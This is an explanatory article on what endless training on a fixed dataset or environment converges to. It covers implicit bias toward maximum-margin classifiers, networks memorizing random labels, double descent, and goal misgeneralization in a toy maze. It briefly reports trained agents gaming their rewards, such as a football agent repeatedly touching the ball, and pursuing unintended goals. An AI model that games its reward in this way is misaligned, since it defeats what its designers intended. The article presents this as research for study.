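# What unlimited training on a fixed dataset or environment converges to

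## What training without end on fixed data means

Machine learning builds a program by adjusting a large collection of numbers, a little at a time, in response to examples or to trial and error. In practice someone stops the process because the money has run out or because performance on new cases no longer improves. A common thought experiment supposes that the adjusting continues forever while the examples, or the game in which the program practises, stay the same. The program might end up as a table of stored answers, a rule that also covers cases outside the training data, or a trick that works only because of some accident in the game. It might also never settle. The outcome matters in practice because many real training runs pass over the same data many times. It also comes up in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, where some writers use the limit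 of long training to infer what kind of system training produces.

### Terms

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, an image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, and a language model takes text and returns probabilities for the next word. Most of the models discussed here are neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple arithmetic and can have from a few thousand to many billions of parameters.

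The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training examples. Its gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest, and a gradient step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. If θ is the parameters, L the loss and η the step size, one step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). Each step usually uses only a small batch of examples. An epoch is one full pass over the training examples.

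Reinforcement learning trains an agent without right answers to copy. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a reward, a number that the designer attaches to outcomes (say, 1 for collecting a coin and 0 for everything else). Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value of a policy in a given state as the expected return, where the return is the sum of γ^t·r_t. Here r_t is the reward at time t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise its value. In the most direct method, the agent plays some episodes, and a gradient step then makes an action more likely if a better-than-average return followed it.

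The idealization lets the number of training steps go to infinity while the data or environment, the model size, and the training method stay fixed. After the first epoch, every example is a repeat, unlike in training on unlimited fresh data.

*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) compares training on reused data with training on fresh data. One set of networks learned to classify 50,000 images, reusing them for 100 epochs. A matching set took the same number of steps, with the same settings, on 5 million images that each appeared once. The images were synthetic imitations of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, because CIFAR-10 is too small for the comparison. The two sets did about equally well on new images until the first had nearly fitted its 50,000 images, with 1% of them still wrong; across 500 randomly sampled network designs,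 the results were often within 3% of each other.

The comparison deliberately ends at that point because, with further steps, the run on fresh data keeps improving, while the run on reused data essentially stops changing once its training error is close to zero. The two networks can also end up giving different answers. If 70% of the images of a certain sort are labelled "cat" and the rest "dog", a network trained on endless fresh data ends up answering "cat" every time. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a large network that has fitted a finite sample exactly (known as interpolation) to answer "dog" on roughly 30% of new images of that sort, matching the proportion of labels.

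### Three things that can be fixed

The simplest case is a finite set of labelled examples. The loss depends only on the model's outputs at those inputs, so a dataset of 50,000 images constrains the model at only 50,000 points.

Learning from a finite log of recorded experience looks similar but is harder. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a set-up in which another policy collects the data once, the data stay fixed during training, and the learner acts in the environment only after training ends. One of its examples is hospital treatment records, because hospitals would not let a partly trained policy experiment on patients. The learner has to do better than the behaviour in the log, so it must estimate what would have happened under actions that were not taken. If the log contains no route to a high reward, the learner may have no way to discover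 one, however long it trains. According to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the dominant response has been to treat actions outside the log pessimistically.

A simulator that the agent can replay at will differs from a fixed dataset because only the rules are fixed, and the agent's experience depends on what it does. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that in the usual set-up for old Atari games, almost every game begins from the same state each time, and the same sequence of actions always has the same outcome. Even so, an agent with four possible moves can choose from about 10^60 different sequences of 100 moves.

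A labelled set and a log confine the learner to finitely many situations, however long training lasts. A simulator does this in practice only if it is small, like a single maze, or if the agent has settled on one route and stopped trying others. Some simulators hardly confine the agent. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that an agent in simulated physics cannot feasibly try every possible starting position. Games that build their levels from a random seed may or may not confine the agent, depending on how many seeds it may use. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that the standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of such games, trains on a fixed set of 200 levels and tests on the full range. CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps towards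 a coin, can supply unlimited levels. An agent that draws a new CoinRun level for every episode is nominally in a fixed environment, but its position is much closer to that of a learner with unlimited fresh data.

### One maze, three policies

Suppose an agent trains in a single maze with a corridor six squares long. The agent starts at the left end, and a coin worth 1 lies at the right end. A wall fills the third square, with a detour up and over it, and there is an empty recess below the fifth square. The shortest route to the coin is right, up, right, right, down, right, right. With a discount factor of 0.9, this route earns 0.9^6, or about 0.53, which is the most any policy can earn.

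At least three policies earn it. The first plays the seven moves from a stored list. The second makes for the right-hand end of the maze by whatever open squares lead there. The third makes for the coin. They come apart only when somebody changes the maze:

| Policy | Training maze | Coin moved into the recess | Wall and detour moved one square to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the stored list | Gets the coin | Ends at the right-hand end, misses the coin | Gets stuck against the wall |
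| Go right | Gets the coin | Ends at the right-hand end, misses the coin | Gets the coin |
| Go to the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |

More training in the original maze cannot separate the three, because they make the same moves from the same start and therefore collect the same reward and would generate the same data for the next step. Murphy notes that one problem can have several optimal policies with the same value. Which one training reaches depends on the starting parameters, the order of events during the run, and the method's implicit bias, meaning its tendency to pick one solution among many that fit equally well.

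The stored list has one weakness that training can detect. Agents usually make some random moves to explore while they learn, and after a single random move the rest of the list no longer matches the agent's position. A table that stores one move for each square still works after a random move, and in this maze it does as well as the other two policies from every square. But if the wall moves, the table fails as the list does, because its entry for the second square is still "up" and there is no longer an opening there.

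*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the same three outcomes for a maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal, and proposes a way to tell them apart by measurement. The method compares two explanations of a path through a grid. One is that something was trying to reach a particular square, and the other is that a policy with no goal produced the path. The method favors the explanation that gives the path the higher probability. In a check on generated example paths, it assigned a probability of 0.9999 to goal-seeking for a path that ran competently to where the goal used to be, and the same for a path that found the goal wherever it was. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point moved.

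The ordinary path in the unchanged maze also scored 0.9999, but a memorized route would look the same there, so the measure is informative only in new situations. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is also hard to use beyond toy problems, because the computation quickly becomes intractable.

These terms are therefore best defined by behaviour in new situations. Memorization means getting the training cases right by storing each one, which doesn't help with held-out data (cases kept back for testing). A lookup-like policy stores a response for each situation in training and has no reliable response to others. A goal-directed policy steers towards the same outcome in new situations, including ones where the familiar actions no longer lead there. The "go right" policy is goal-directed by this definition, but its goal is not the one the designer intended.

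Trained agents can behave as if they were looking up stored moves. *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2018) tested an agent trained on Ms. Pac-Man by placing one extra pellet right beside a path it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and carried on with its old moves. Langosco and colleagues expect this behaviour when the training environment has little variety. They expect an agent to pursue a wrong goal competently only when there is enough variety for it to develop robust skills. On that view, training on a single maze would tend to produce a memorised route, though a particular run could turn out differently.

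These categories are less distinct in large models. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes networks that memorize odd or mislabelled examples and still apply a sound general rule to everything else. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks with equal performance on the training set may compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and that this is why they behave differently on other data.

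### Overfitting a sample and exploiting a quirk

A learner overfits when it fits accidents of its particular data. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example on a small grid. An agent that goes left collects 0.6 every three steps, and one that goes right collects 1 every six steps on average. Going left is better, at 0.2 per step against about 0.17. But with only a limited log to learn from, there is about a 58% chance that at least one recorded move on the right appears certain to lead to the reward of 1, because the log has too few attempts to show the failures. The best policy for the log then goes right, and it does worse on the real grid. A longer log would correct this error, but longer training on the same log only reinforces it.

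Quirk exploitation means scoring well through a bug or other unintended feature of the environment. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reports that a perfectly timed sequence of actions can trigger a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The agent has made no mistake about its environment here, and the trick may be the true optimum of the game as built. If so, more play will strengthen it, and the remedy is to change the game or the reward.

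Designers can tell overfitting from a quirk by testing the learner on new cases from the same source. If the score drops, the learner has overfitted its sample. If the score holds up but the designers still dislike the behaviour, it is probably a quirk.

If the maze is one draw from a large family of mazes, the stored list overfits a sample of one. If the maze is the whole environment, the list is an optimal policy that relies on the maze never changing.

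The "go right" policy in the maze with the moved coin is a different case. Langosco and colleagues distinguish such cases from faulty rewards by how well the policy scores on its reward. A policy that exploits a badly specified reward scores highly on it, whereas "go right" scores poorly because it pursues something else.

### Whether there is a limit

For small, fully known problems, the limit exists and a computer can find it. Value iteration, a standard method that Murphy describes, repeatedly updates an estimate of the reward obtainable from each state. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a hundred sweeps cut the error to less than a thirty-thousandth of its original size. The values converge to a single answer even when several policies are equally good. Mathematicians can also prove what happens to some very simple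 classifiers under unlimited training.

Neural networks have no such general guarantee, and an example with one parameter shows why. The loss L = ½aw² is lowest at w = 0, and a gradient step of size η replaces w with (1 − ηa)w. At η = 0.1 and a = 5, w halves at every step and converges to 0. At a = 20 it flips between two values forever, and at any larger a it diverges. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) finds that network training can run in a regime where nearby stationary points are too sharply curved for the step size, and that the loss still falls in the long run, though unevenly. *GD doesn't make the cut* (2024) reports an experiment in which the loss never rose and stayed exactly constant over the last 1,000 iterations, while the overall size of the weights kept jumping between two separate ranges.

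It matters whether the parameters, the model's behaviour, or only the loss is supposed to converge. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) uses averages over time, which may settle even though the weights keep moving. Its main assumption is that these averages do settle.

Training can also get stuck at a poor solution. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) proves that once a whole layer of these units is inactive, the gradient for the parameters up to and including that layer is zero at every later step, so further training cannot reactivate the layer.

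Reinforcement learning adds another source of instability, because each change to the policy changes the data the agent collects next. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* trained DQN, a well-known neural-network learner, on 60 Atari games and compared its scores at four checkpoints. The score after 200 million frames was the highest of the four in only 35 games. With five runs per game, none of the declines was statistically significant, so this is better evidence of noise and stalling than of collapse.

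Even where a limit exists, a feasible training run may stop far from it. Some networks fit their training set early and generalize only after many more steps. In the maze above, seven random moves are all correct once in 16,384 attempts. If the coin lay 50 exact moves away, the figure would be about one in 10^30. An agent that never stopped trying random moves would eventually find that coin, and its limiting policy would collect it, but any feasible run would end without a reward. Something similar happens in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where learners' scores stagnate because they cannot find any further rewards.

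## A linear classifier trained forever on separable data

Mathematicians can prove what training converges to for some simple models, including linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight, adds the results to get a score w·x, and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the score. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analysed how gradient descent trains such a classifier on linearly separable data, meaning data for which at least one choice of weights gets every training example right.

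Let z = yx be each input multiplied by its label. The classifier is then correct on an example when w·z is positive, and the logistic loss, the standard choice for this task, is the sum of log(1 + e^(−w·z)) over the examples. Suppose the training set has three examples, with z equal to (3,1), (1,3) and (10,2).

### Why the weights never stop growing

The logistic loss of an example falls as its score rises, but it never reaches zero. The weights (1,1) give the three examples scores of 4, 4 and 12 and a total loss of about 0.036. Doubling the weights to (2,2) doubles every score and cuts the loss to about 0.0007. Doubling any weights that classify every example correctly also lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it.

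Soudry and colleagues show in a few lines that gradient descent cannot stall at a flat point. The downhill direction is a sum of the examples, each multiplied by a positive number (for the logistic loss, 1/(1 + e^(w·z))). Any vector that separates the data has a positive dot product with every example, and therefore with the sum, so the sum cannot be zero at finite weights. But gradient descent with a small enough step size always drives the gradient of a smooth loss like this one towards zero. This can happen only if every score, and with it the length of w, goes to infinity.

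### Why the direction settles

The length of w doesn't affect the classifier's answers, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves the sign of every score alone. Only the direction matters. Soudry and colleagues prove that

w(t) = w\* log t + ρ(t),

where t is the number of steps and w\* is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, and grows no faster than log log t in the exceptions. Dividing by the length of w then leaves only the direction of w\*. This is the maximum-margin separator: of all the boundaries that classify the training set correctly, it is the one whose nearest training example is as far away as possible. It is also the solution of a support vector machine, an older method that searches for the widest gap on purpose. Nothing in the logistic loss mentions a gap.

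This happens because the weight multiplying each example is close to e^(−w·z) once the scores are large, so an example with a high score hardly contributes. At w = (1,1), the example (10,2) gets about one three-thousandth of the weight of either of the other two, and its share keeps shrinking as w grows. The update ends up as a mixture of only the lowest-scoring examples, called the support vectors. The support vectors also balance each other. If w tilts towards (3,1), the score of (1,3) drops, that example gets more weight, and the next steps tilt w back.

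For the three examples, w\* = (1/4, 1/4). It gives (3,1) and (1,3) scores of 1 and (10,2) a score of 3. It equals one sixteenth of (3,1) plus one sixteenth of (1,3), so deleting (10,2) from the training set would not change the limit.

The first step of training points in a different direction from the limit. At w = 0 every example has the same weight, so the first step is along their sum, (14,6), and (10,2) contributes most of that. This direction gives a new point (1,−2) a score of 14 − 12 = 2, so the answer is +1. The limiting direction gives it 1/4 − 2/4 = −1/4, so the answer is −1. Both classifiers get all three training examples right. With a step size of 0.05, the answer for (1,−2) changes at the second step and never changes back.

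### How long the approach takes

The loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the direction of w and the margin normally approach their limits only as 1/log t. The growth of w slows because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores increase. After t steps the updates are of size about 1/t, so their sum, and therefore w, grows like log t.

In the three-example dataset, the remainder happens to end up parallel to w\*. As a result, w(t) approaches (1/4, 1/4) × log(16ηt), where η is the step size, and the difference between the two weights shrinks roughly as t^(−1/4). The direction of w(t) settles early, while its length keeps growing slowly, with each weight gaining about 0.58 for every tenfold increase in steps.

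The direction of the weights converges slowly in a smaller example that Soudry and colleagues use to show that their rates are tight. It has one data point, (1,0), and an exponential loss e^(−w·z), with steps so small that training is continuous. If the weights start at (0,1), the first weight at time t is log(t + 1), and the second stays at 1 forever because the data point's second coordinate is 0. The direction of w approaches (1,0) only because the first weight outgrows the second. At t = 1,000,000 the loss is about one in a million, but w is still 4.1 degrees away from its limiting direction. Getting within one degree takes until t is about 8 × 10^24, far longer than any feasible run.

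The slowness comes from plain gradient descent, not the data. Soudry and colleagues report follow-up work in which rescaling the gradient, so that the steps do not shrink as the gradient does, reduces the error to about log t/√t.

Slow changes in the classifier's direction can still matter after it fits the training set. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that when inputs have more features than there are examples, infinitely many directions label the training data correctly, but only some generalize well. Standard results in learning theory bound the error on new data for classifiers with a large margin, so a growing margin is a reason to expect improvement, though not a guarantee for any particular dataset.

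The loss on held-out data can mislead because it can keep rising after the classifier has stopped changing any answers. If the limiting classifier gets even one held-out example wrong, its confidence in that wrong answer grows with the length of w, and the held-out loss rises without bound as log t. For example, if the correct answer for (1,−2) were +1, the loss on that point would grow as about ¼ log t.

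Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, while the share of validation images misclassified fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. The pattern fits the theorem, though the theorem does not cover this kind of network, and 0.2 percentage points in a single run is a small improvement.

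### The same data with a different method

The maximum-margin result depends on both the loss and the training method, and changing either can change the limit even when the data stay the same. The table gives the outcome for the three examples and for a training set containing only (3,1).

| Training set | Method | Where the weights go | Answer for (1,−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Logistic loss, gradient descent | Infinity, along (1,1) | −1 |
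| All three | Squared loss, gradient descent | (0.046, 0.343) | −1 |
| All three | Logistic loss with very strong weight decay (λ = 100) | (0.054, 0.026) | +1 |
| Only (3,1) | Logistic loss, gradient descent | Infinity, along (3,1) | +1 |
| Only (3,1) | Squared loss from (0,0) | (0.3, 0.1) | +1 |
| Only (3,1) | Squared loss from (0,1) | Stays at (0,1) | −1 |
| Only (3,1) | Logistic loss, Adam without its stability constant | Infinity, along (1,1) | −1 |

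The squared loss penalizes the distance between each score and a target, here 1, so it can have a minimum at finite weights. When many weight vectors fit the data exactly, gradient descent from zero finds the shortest one. For the single example (3,1), that is (0.3, 0.1). A run that starts at (0,1) already fits the example and never moves, so the starting point has a permanent effect. With the logistic loss, that effect disappears. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) stresses that the maximum-margin limit depends on neither the starting point nor the step size, as long as the step is not too large. With all three examples, no weights hit every target, and minimizing the squared loss gives a compromise. The example (10,2) has a large influence on it because the squared loss also penalizes scores that are too high.

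Weight decay adds a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss. The sum has a single finite minimum, and gradient descent converges to it at a geometric rate. That minimum generally isn't the maximum-margin separator, but its direction approaches the maximum-margin one as λ shrinks towards zero, a result that Soudry and colleagues credit to Rosset and co-workers. As λ grows, the weights stay so small that all examples count almost equally, and the direction approaches (14,6), the same as the first step from zero. In the three-example case, the answer for (1,−2) switches at λ ≈ 64. Training with a little weight decay therefore ends close to the direction that endless training without it approaches, and gets there much sooner.

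Adam, the most commonly used optimizer for neural networks, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, plus a small stability constant ε. With ε at zero, every weight moves by about the same amount whatever the size of its gradient. For the single example (3,1), both weights grow at the same rate, so the direction is (1,1). In general, this version of Adam maximizes a different margin, which measures the length of w by its largest weight (the max-norm) instead of by Euclidean length. On the three examples, the two margins happen to favour the same direction.

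With a positive ε, the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε, Adam's steps become proportional to the gradient, and the limit is the ordinary maximum-margin separator. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long this takes when every step uses the whole training set and the step size falls over time. If the step size falls as 1/√t, Adam's steps start to resemble gradient steps after a number of iterations proportional to (log 1/ε)², which is a few hundred times an unknown constant for the common default of ε = 10^(−8). The classifier at that point still nearly maximizes the max-norm margin. The number of steps needed to move it a fixed distance towards the ordinary maximum-margin separator grows as a power of 1/ε. Fan and Szepesvári do not determine the power, but if it were 1, the move would take on the order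 of 100 million steps. If the step size falls as 1/t, the number of steps needed is exponential in 1/ε.

So a real run of Adam may stay near a classifier that is not its limit until training stops. In an experiment in the 2017 paper, Adam had not reached the maximum-margin separator after two million epochs. Soudry and colleagues took this as a sign that Adam has a different bias. That is a fair description of any run of that length, but such an experiment cannot show whether Adam has a different limit or just hasn't reached the maximum-margin separator yet. Fan and Szepesvári add that the late change of direction can make the classifier better or worse on new data, which links the change to grokking.

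Adam's limit also depends on how many examples it sees at each step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, fed one example at a time, provably converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier, whereas Adam fed the whole set at once tends to the max-norm one. Both analyses assume a version of Adam in which ε plays no role. Plain gradient descent is more robust. In experiments by Soudry and colleagues, neither momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) nor random small batches visibly changed its limit.

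The direction that gradient descent converges to also depends on the units of the inputs. Recording the second feature in units ten times smaller changes the example (3,1) to (3,10) and the new point to (1,−20). The training set contains the same information, but gradient descent now converges to the direction (3,10), which gives the new point a score of −197 and changes its predicted label from +1 to −1.

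According to *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026), results about implicit bias do not by themselves imply that one optimizer generalizes better than another. That depends on whether the kind of margin a method maximizes suits the data. The proofs do show that the limit on a fixed dataset depends on the training method.

### What carries over to deep networks

A deep network whose layers are all linear still computes a linear function. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, prove that with the logistic loss, the product of the network's weight matrices converges in direction to the same maximum-margin solution.

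Extending the analysis to nonlinear networks requires a substitute for the fact that scaling w scales the scores. Many of these networks have one called homogeneity, which means that multiplying all the parameters by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. A network of ordinary layers with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) is homogeneous if it has no bias terms, the constants usually added to each layer's sums. L is then the number of layers.

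Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, show that once a homogeneous network has fitted its training set, a smoothed version of its margin, normalized for the length of the parameter vector, never decreases. The loss goes to zero and the length to infinity, at rates close to those for a linear classifier. However, the vector's direction is only known to approach a KKT point of the margin problem. Every optimum satisfies the KKT conditions, and for a linear classifier they guarantee the maximum margin, but for a deep network other points can satisfy them too. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that even with two layers of ReLU units, training may converge to a point that is not a local optimum of the margin problem.

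Lyu and Li also left open whether the direction converges, and constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, prove that the direction does converge under a mild technical condition that rules out such functions and that common network layers satisfy. Their proof covers gradient flow, the idealization in which steps are infinitely small. Like Lyu and Li's, it does not apply to networks with bias terms or skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it unchanged).

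*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the result for homogeneous networks to nearly homogeneous ones, including some with skip connections. This requires a stronger starting condition, since the training loss must already be very small relative to the network's departure from homogeneity. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies two optimizers used in practice, with step sizes that shrink over time. It finds that each is biased towards KKT points of its own margin problem, which is a weaker form of the linear result.

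Ordinary training often doesn't meet the conditions of these theorems. Practitioners usually apply weight decay, which keeps the parameters finite, and they rarely train until the loss is tiny. The theorems also assume that the network can fit every example. Large image classifiers often can, even when the labels are random, but no model can fit a dataset that contains the same input twice with different labels, so the loss on such a dataset cannot approach zero.

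Convergence is slow here as well. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a constant step size. After 10,000 epochs, the normalized margin was about 0.00018 and still rising slowly. In a second run, they raised the step size as the loss fell, and the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs, with a training loss below 10^(−800).

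## Image classifiers that learn random labels

The margin theorems apply to any labels a network can fit, including random ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how well ordinary image classifiers fit random labels.

### A network as a table

"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" describes experiments on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The experiments replaced every training label with a random one that stayed the same in every epoch, and left the networks and optimizer settings unchanged. The CIFAR-10 networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters. Two were convolutional (they scan an image with small filters) and two were fully connected. The table gives the percentage of images classified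 correctly after training without weight decay or other regularization (measures to limit overfitting).

| Network and dataset | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.4 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
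| Fully connected, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.5 | 59.8 | 95.2 | 0.1 |

On new images, the networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing, which would get 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise.

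Zhang and colleagues proved that a network doesn't need to be large to fit random labels. A two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any answers on n different inputs of d numbers each. The construction places the inputs along a line and gives each input a unit that switches on just before its position. Suppose three inputs land at positions 1, 2 and 3, the units switch on at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the required answers are 1, 0 and 1. At position 1 only the first unit is active, with an output of 0.5, so it needs a weight of 2. At position 2 the first unit contributes 3, so the second unit needs a weight of −6 to cancel it. At position 3 the first two units contribute −4 in total, so the third needs a weight of 10 to bring the sum to 1. The same procedure works for any answers. For CIFAR-10 it takes a little over 100,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest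 network in the experiment.

These networks can therefore store an arbitrary label for each training image, and ordinary training easily finds weights that do this. A training accuracy of 100% is almost useless for predicting accuracy on new images, since the same network reaches it with a test accuracy of 86% when trained on the true labels and 10% when trained on random ones. The network has enough capacity to memorize the training set, so a lack of capacity can't explain the 86%.

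The experiment does not show that a network trained on real labels stores them in a table. A pure lookup table would give no label for a new image, but a table that returned the label of the most similar stored image would get some new images right. Test accuracy alone therefore can't show how a network fits true labels.

Regularization improved test accuracy but did not explain the results. On ImageNet with true labels, data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay together raised test accuracy from 59.8% to 77.8%. Augmentation, the only one of the three that in effect adds data, raised it to 73.0% on its own. With random ImageNet labels, a network trained with dropout and weight decay still reached 91.2% training accuracy. The one exception was on CIFAR-10, where AlexNet with weight decay failed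 to converge on random labels. A penalty can evidently be strong enough to keep a given network from memorizing its training labels.

### Patterns first, exceptions later

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) doubted that networks fit real data the same way they fit noise. They reasoned that a learner that memorizes examples one by one should find them all about equally hard. They trained a network for one epoch 100 times, each time with different starting weights and a different order of examples. On real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When they replaced the inputs with noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Adding examples also increased the time needed to fit the training set far more for noise than for real data, as expected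 if real examples share patterns.

They then randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. Over the same period, more and more images lay close to a boundary between two predicted classes, which suggests that the networks were forming small regions to fit individual exceptions.

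Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) found the same order of learning in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*. They gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. Their two larger networks learned only the correctly labelled images for the first 100 epochs, and their smallest did so for the first 300.

The order in which a network learns patterns and exceptions matters a great deal if training stops early, but less if training never stops, because the network eventually learns the exceptions too. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout in particular could hold back the fitting of random labels without hurting accuracy on real ones, but they describe this as control over the speed of memorization.

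### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found in *Deep Double Descent* that test error can fall, rise and then fall again during training. They trained networks for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class CIFAR-100, after giving 10% or 20% of the training images a randomly chosen wrong label. The order of learning would explain the first fall, as the network learns the patterns, and the rise, as it learns the exceptions, but it doesn't obviously predict the second fall.

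How test error changed during training depended on the size of the network. In networks too small to fit the training set, it kept falling. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training set, it fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In large networks, it fell, rose until the network had roughly fitted the training set, and then fell again, a pattern Nakkiran and colleagues call epoch-wise double descent. With 10% wrong labels, the final error could be lower than the first minimum. With 20% wrong labels, they saw double descent under every optimizer and step-size schedule they tried.

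They defined the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches a training error close to zero (in practice, within 10%). Longer training raises this number. They hypothesized that raising it reduces test error when it is well below or well above the size of the training set, and may increase test error when the two are about equal. A large network trained for long enough passes through this middle range, while a medium-sized one ends its training inside it. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, gives an intuition for the peak in test error. When a network can only just fit the data, there is effectively one solution that fits, and fitting even a few wrong labels ruins its overall structure. A larger network has many solutions that fit, some of them good, and training tends to find a good one, for reasons OpenAI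 described as not yet understood.

Wrong labels appear to be the main condition for the effect. Nakkiran and colleagues found no double descent *over training time* in any of the clean-label settings where they checked for it. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that removing the label noise from a run with double descent over training time removed the second descent. However, Nakkiran and colleagues did see a peak in test error *across network sizes* in several experiments with clean labels, and they argued that label noise is only a proxy for data that are hard to model.

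The network also has to be large enough, and longer training does not make up for a network that is too small. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports that, with 20% noisy labels, convolutional networks below a certain width did not reduce their test error within 4,000 epochs, while wider ones showed double descent. Kubo and colleagues' largest network, with six hidden layers, fitted the wrong labels between about epoch 100 and epoch 7,000 while its test loss rose. The test loss then fell until training ended at epoch 100,000. Their networks with four and two hidden layers fitted the correct and wrong labels as well as the largest one did, but neither showed a second descent in a million epochs.

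Researchers still disagree about the cause. Kubo and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on correctly labelled and mislabelled frogs. The two became less alike as training went on, especially in the layers near the output. The researchers propose that a small part of a large network learns the general pattern while the rest fits the exceptions. This is consistent with their measurements, but they did not test it by intervening on the network. *Forget Me Not* (2025) instead reports that most of the images newly fitted late in training on noisy data have correct labels, and it attributes the recovery in accuracy to these hard but genuine cases. *Two Speeds of Learning* separates a network's last layer from the features that the earlier layers compute. A new last layer fitted to those features classified images better than the network itself did, so the network was making poor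 use of what it had learned.

Two papers play down the importance of double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that double descent across model sizes also occurs in linear models, and that researchers had described it three decades before it became famous. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent matters little in practice because it is no longer expected when practitioners stop training early. That seems right for practitioners, and Nakkiran and colleagues mostly agreed, though they found one case where double descent across model sizes persisted despite early stopping. But the argument doesn't help explain what endless training produces, since such training is never stopped early.

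### Stored examples and stored features

The inner workings of large classifiers are hard to inspect, so Henighan, Carter and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied memorization in a network small enough to draw (*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, 2023). They were partly motivated by language models that reproduce passages of text word for word.

Each input is a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, and each feature has a 99.9% probability of being zero. The network compresses the list to two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the original from them. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is the input, W the weights and b a list of constants. Since Wx is a pair of numbers, the network's representation of any input can be plotted as a point on a plane. Henighan and colleagues varied the number of training examples, T, and trained for 50,000 steps with a little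 weight decay in every run.

With a small number of examples, T, the network represented each one as its own direction in the plane, and the examples formed the corners of a regular polygon. The individual features had no visible order. With about 5,000 examples or more, the network instead represented five of the features, arranged as a pentagon, and mostly left out the other 9,995. A network trained on few examples can reconstruct those examples and little else, while one trained on many reconstructs any input equally well, though only modestly.

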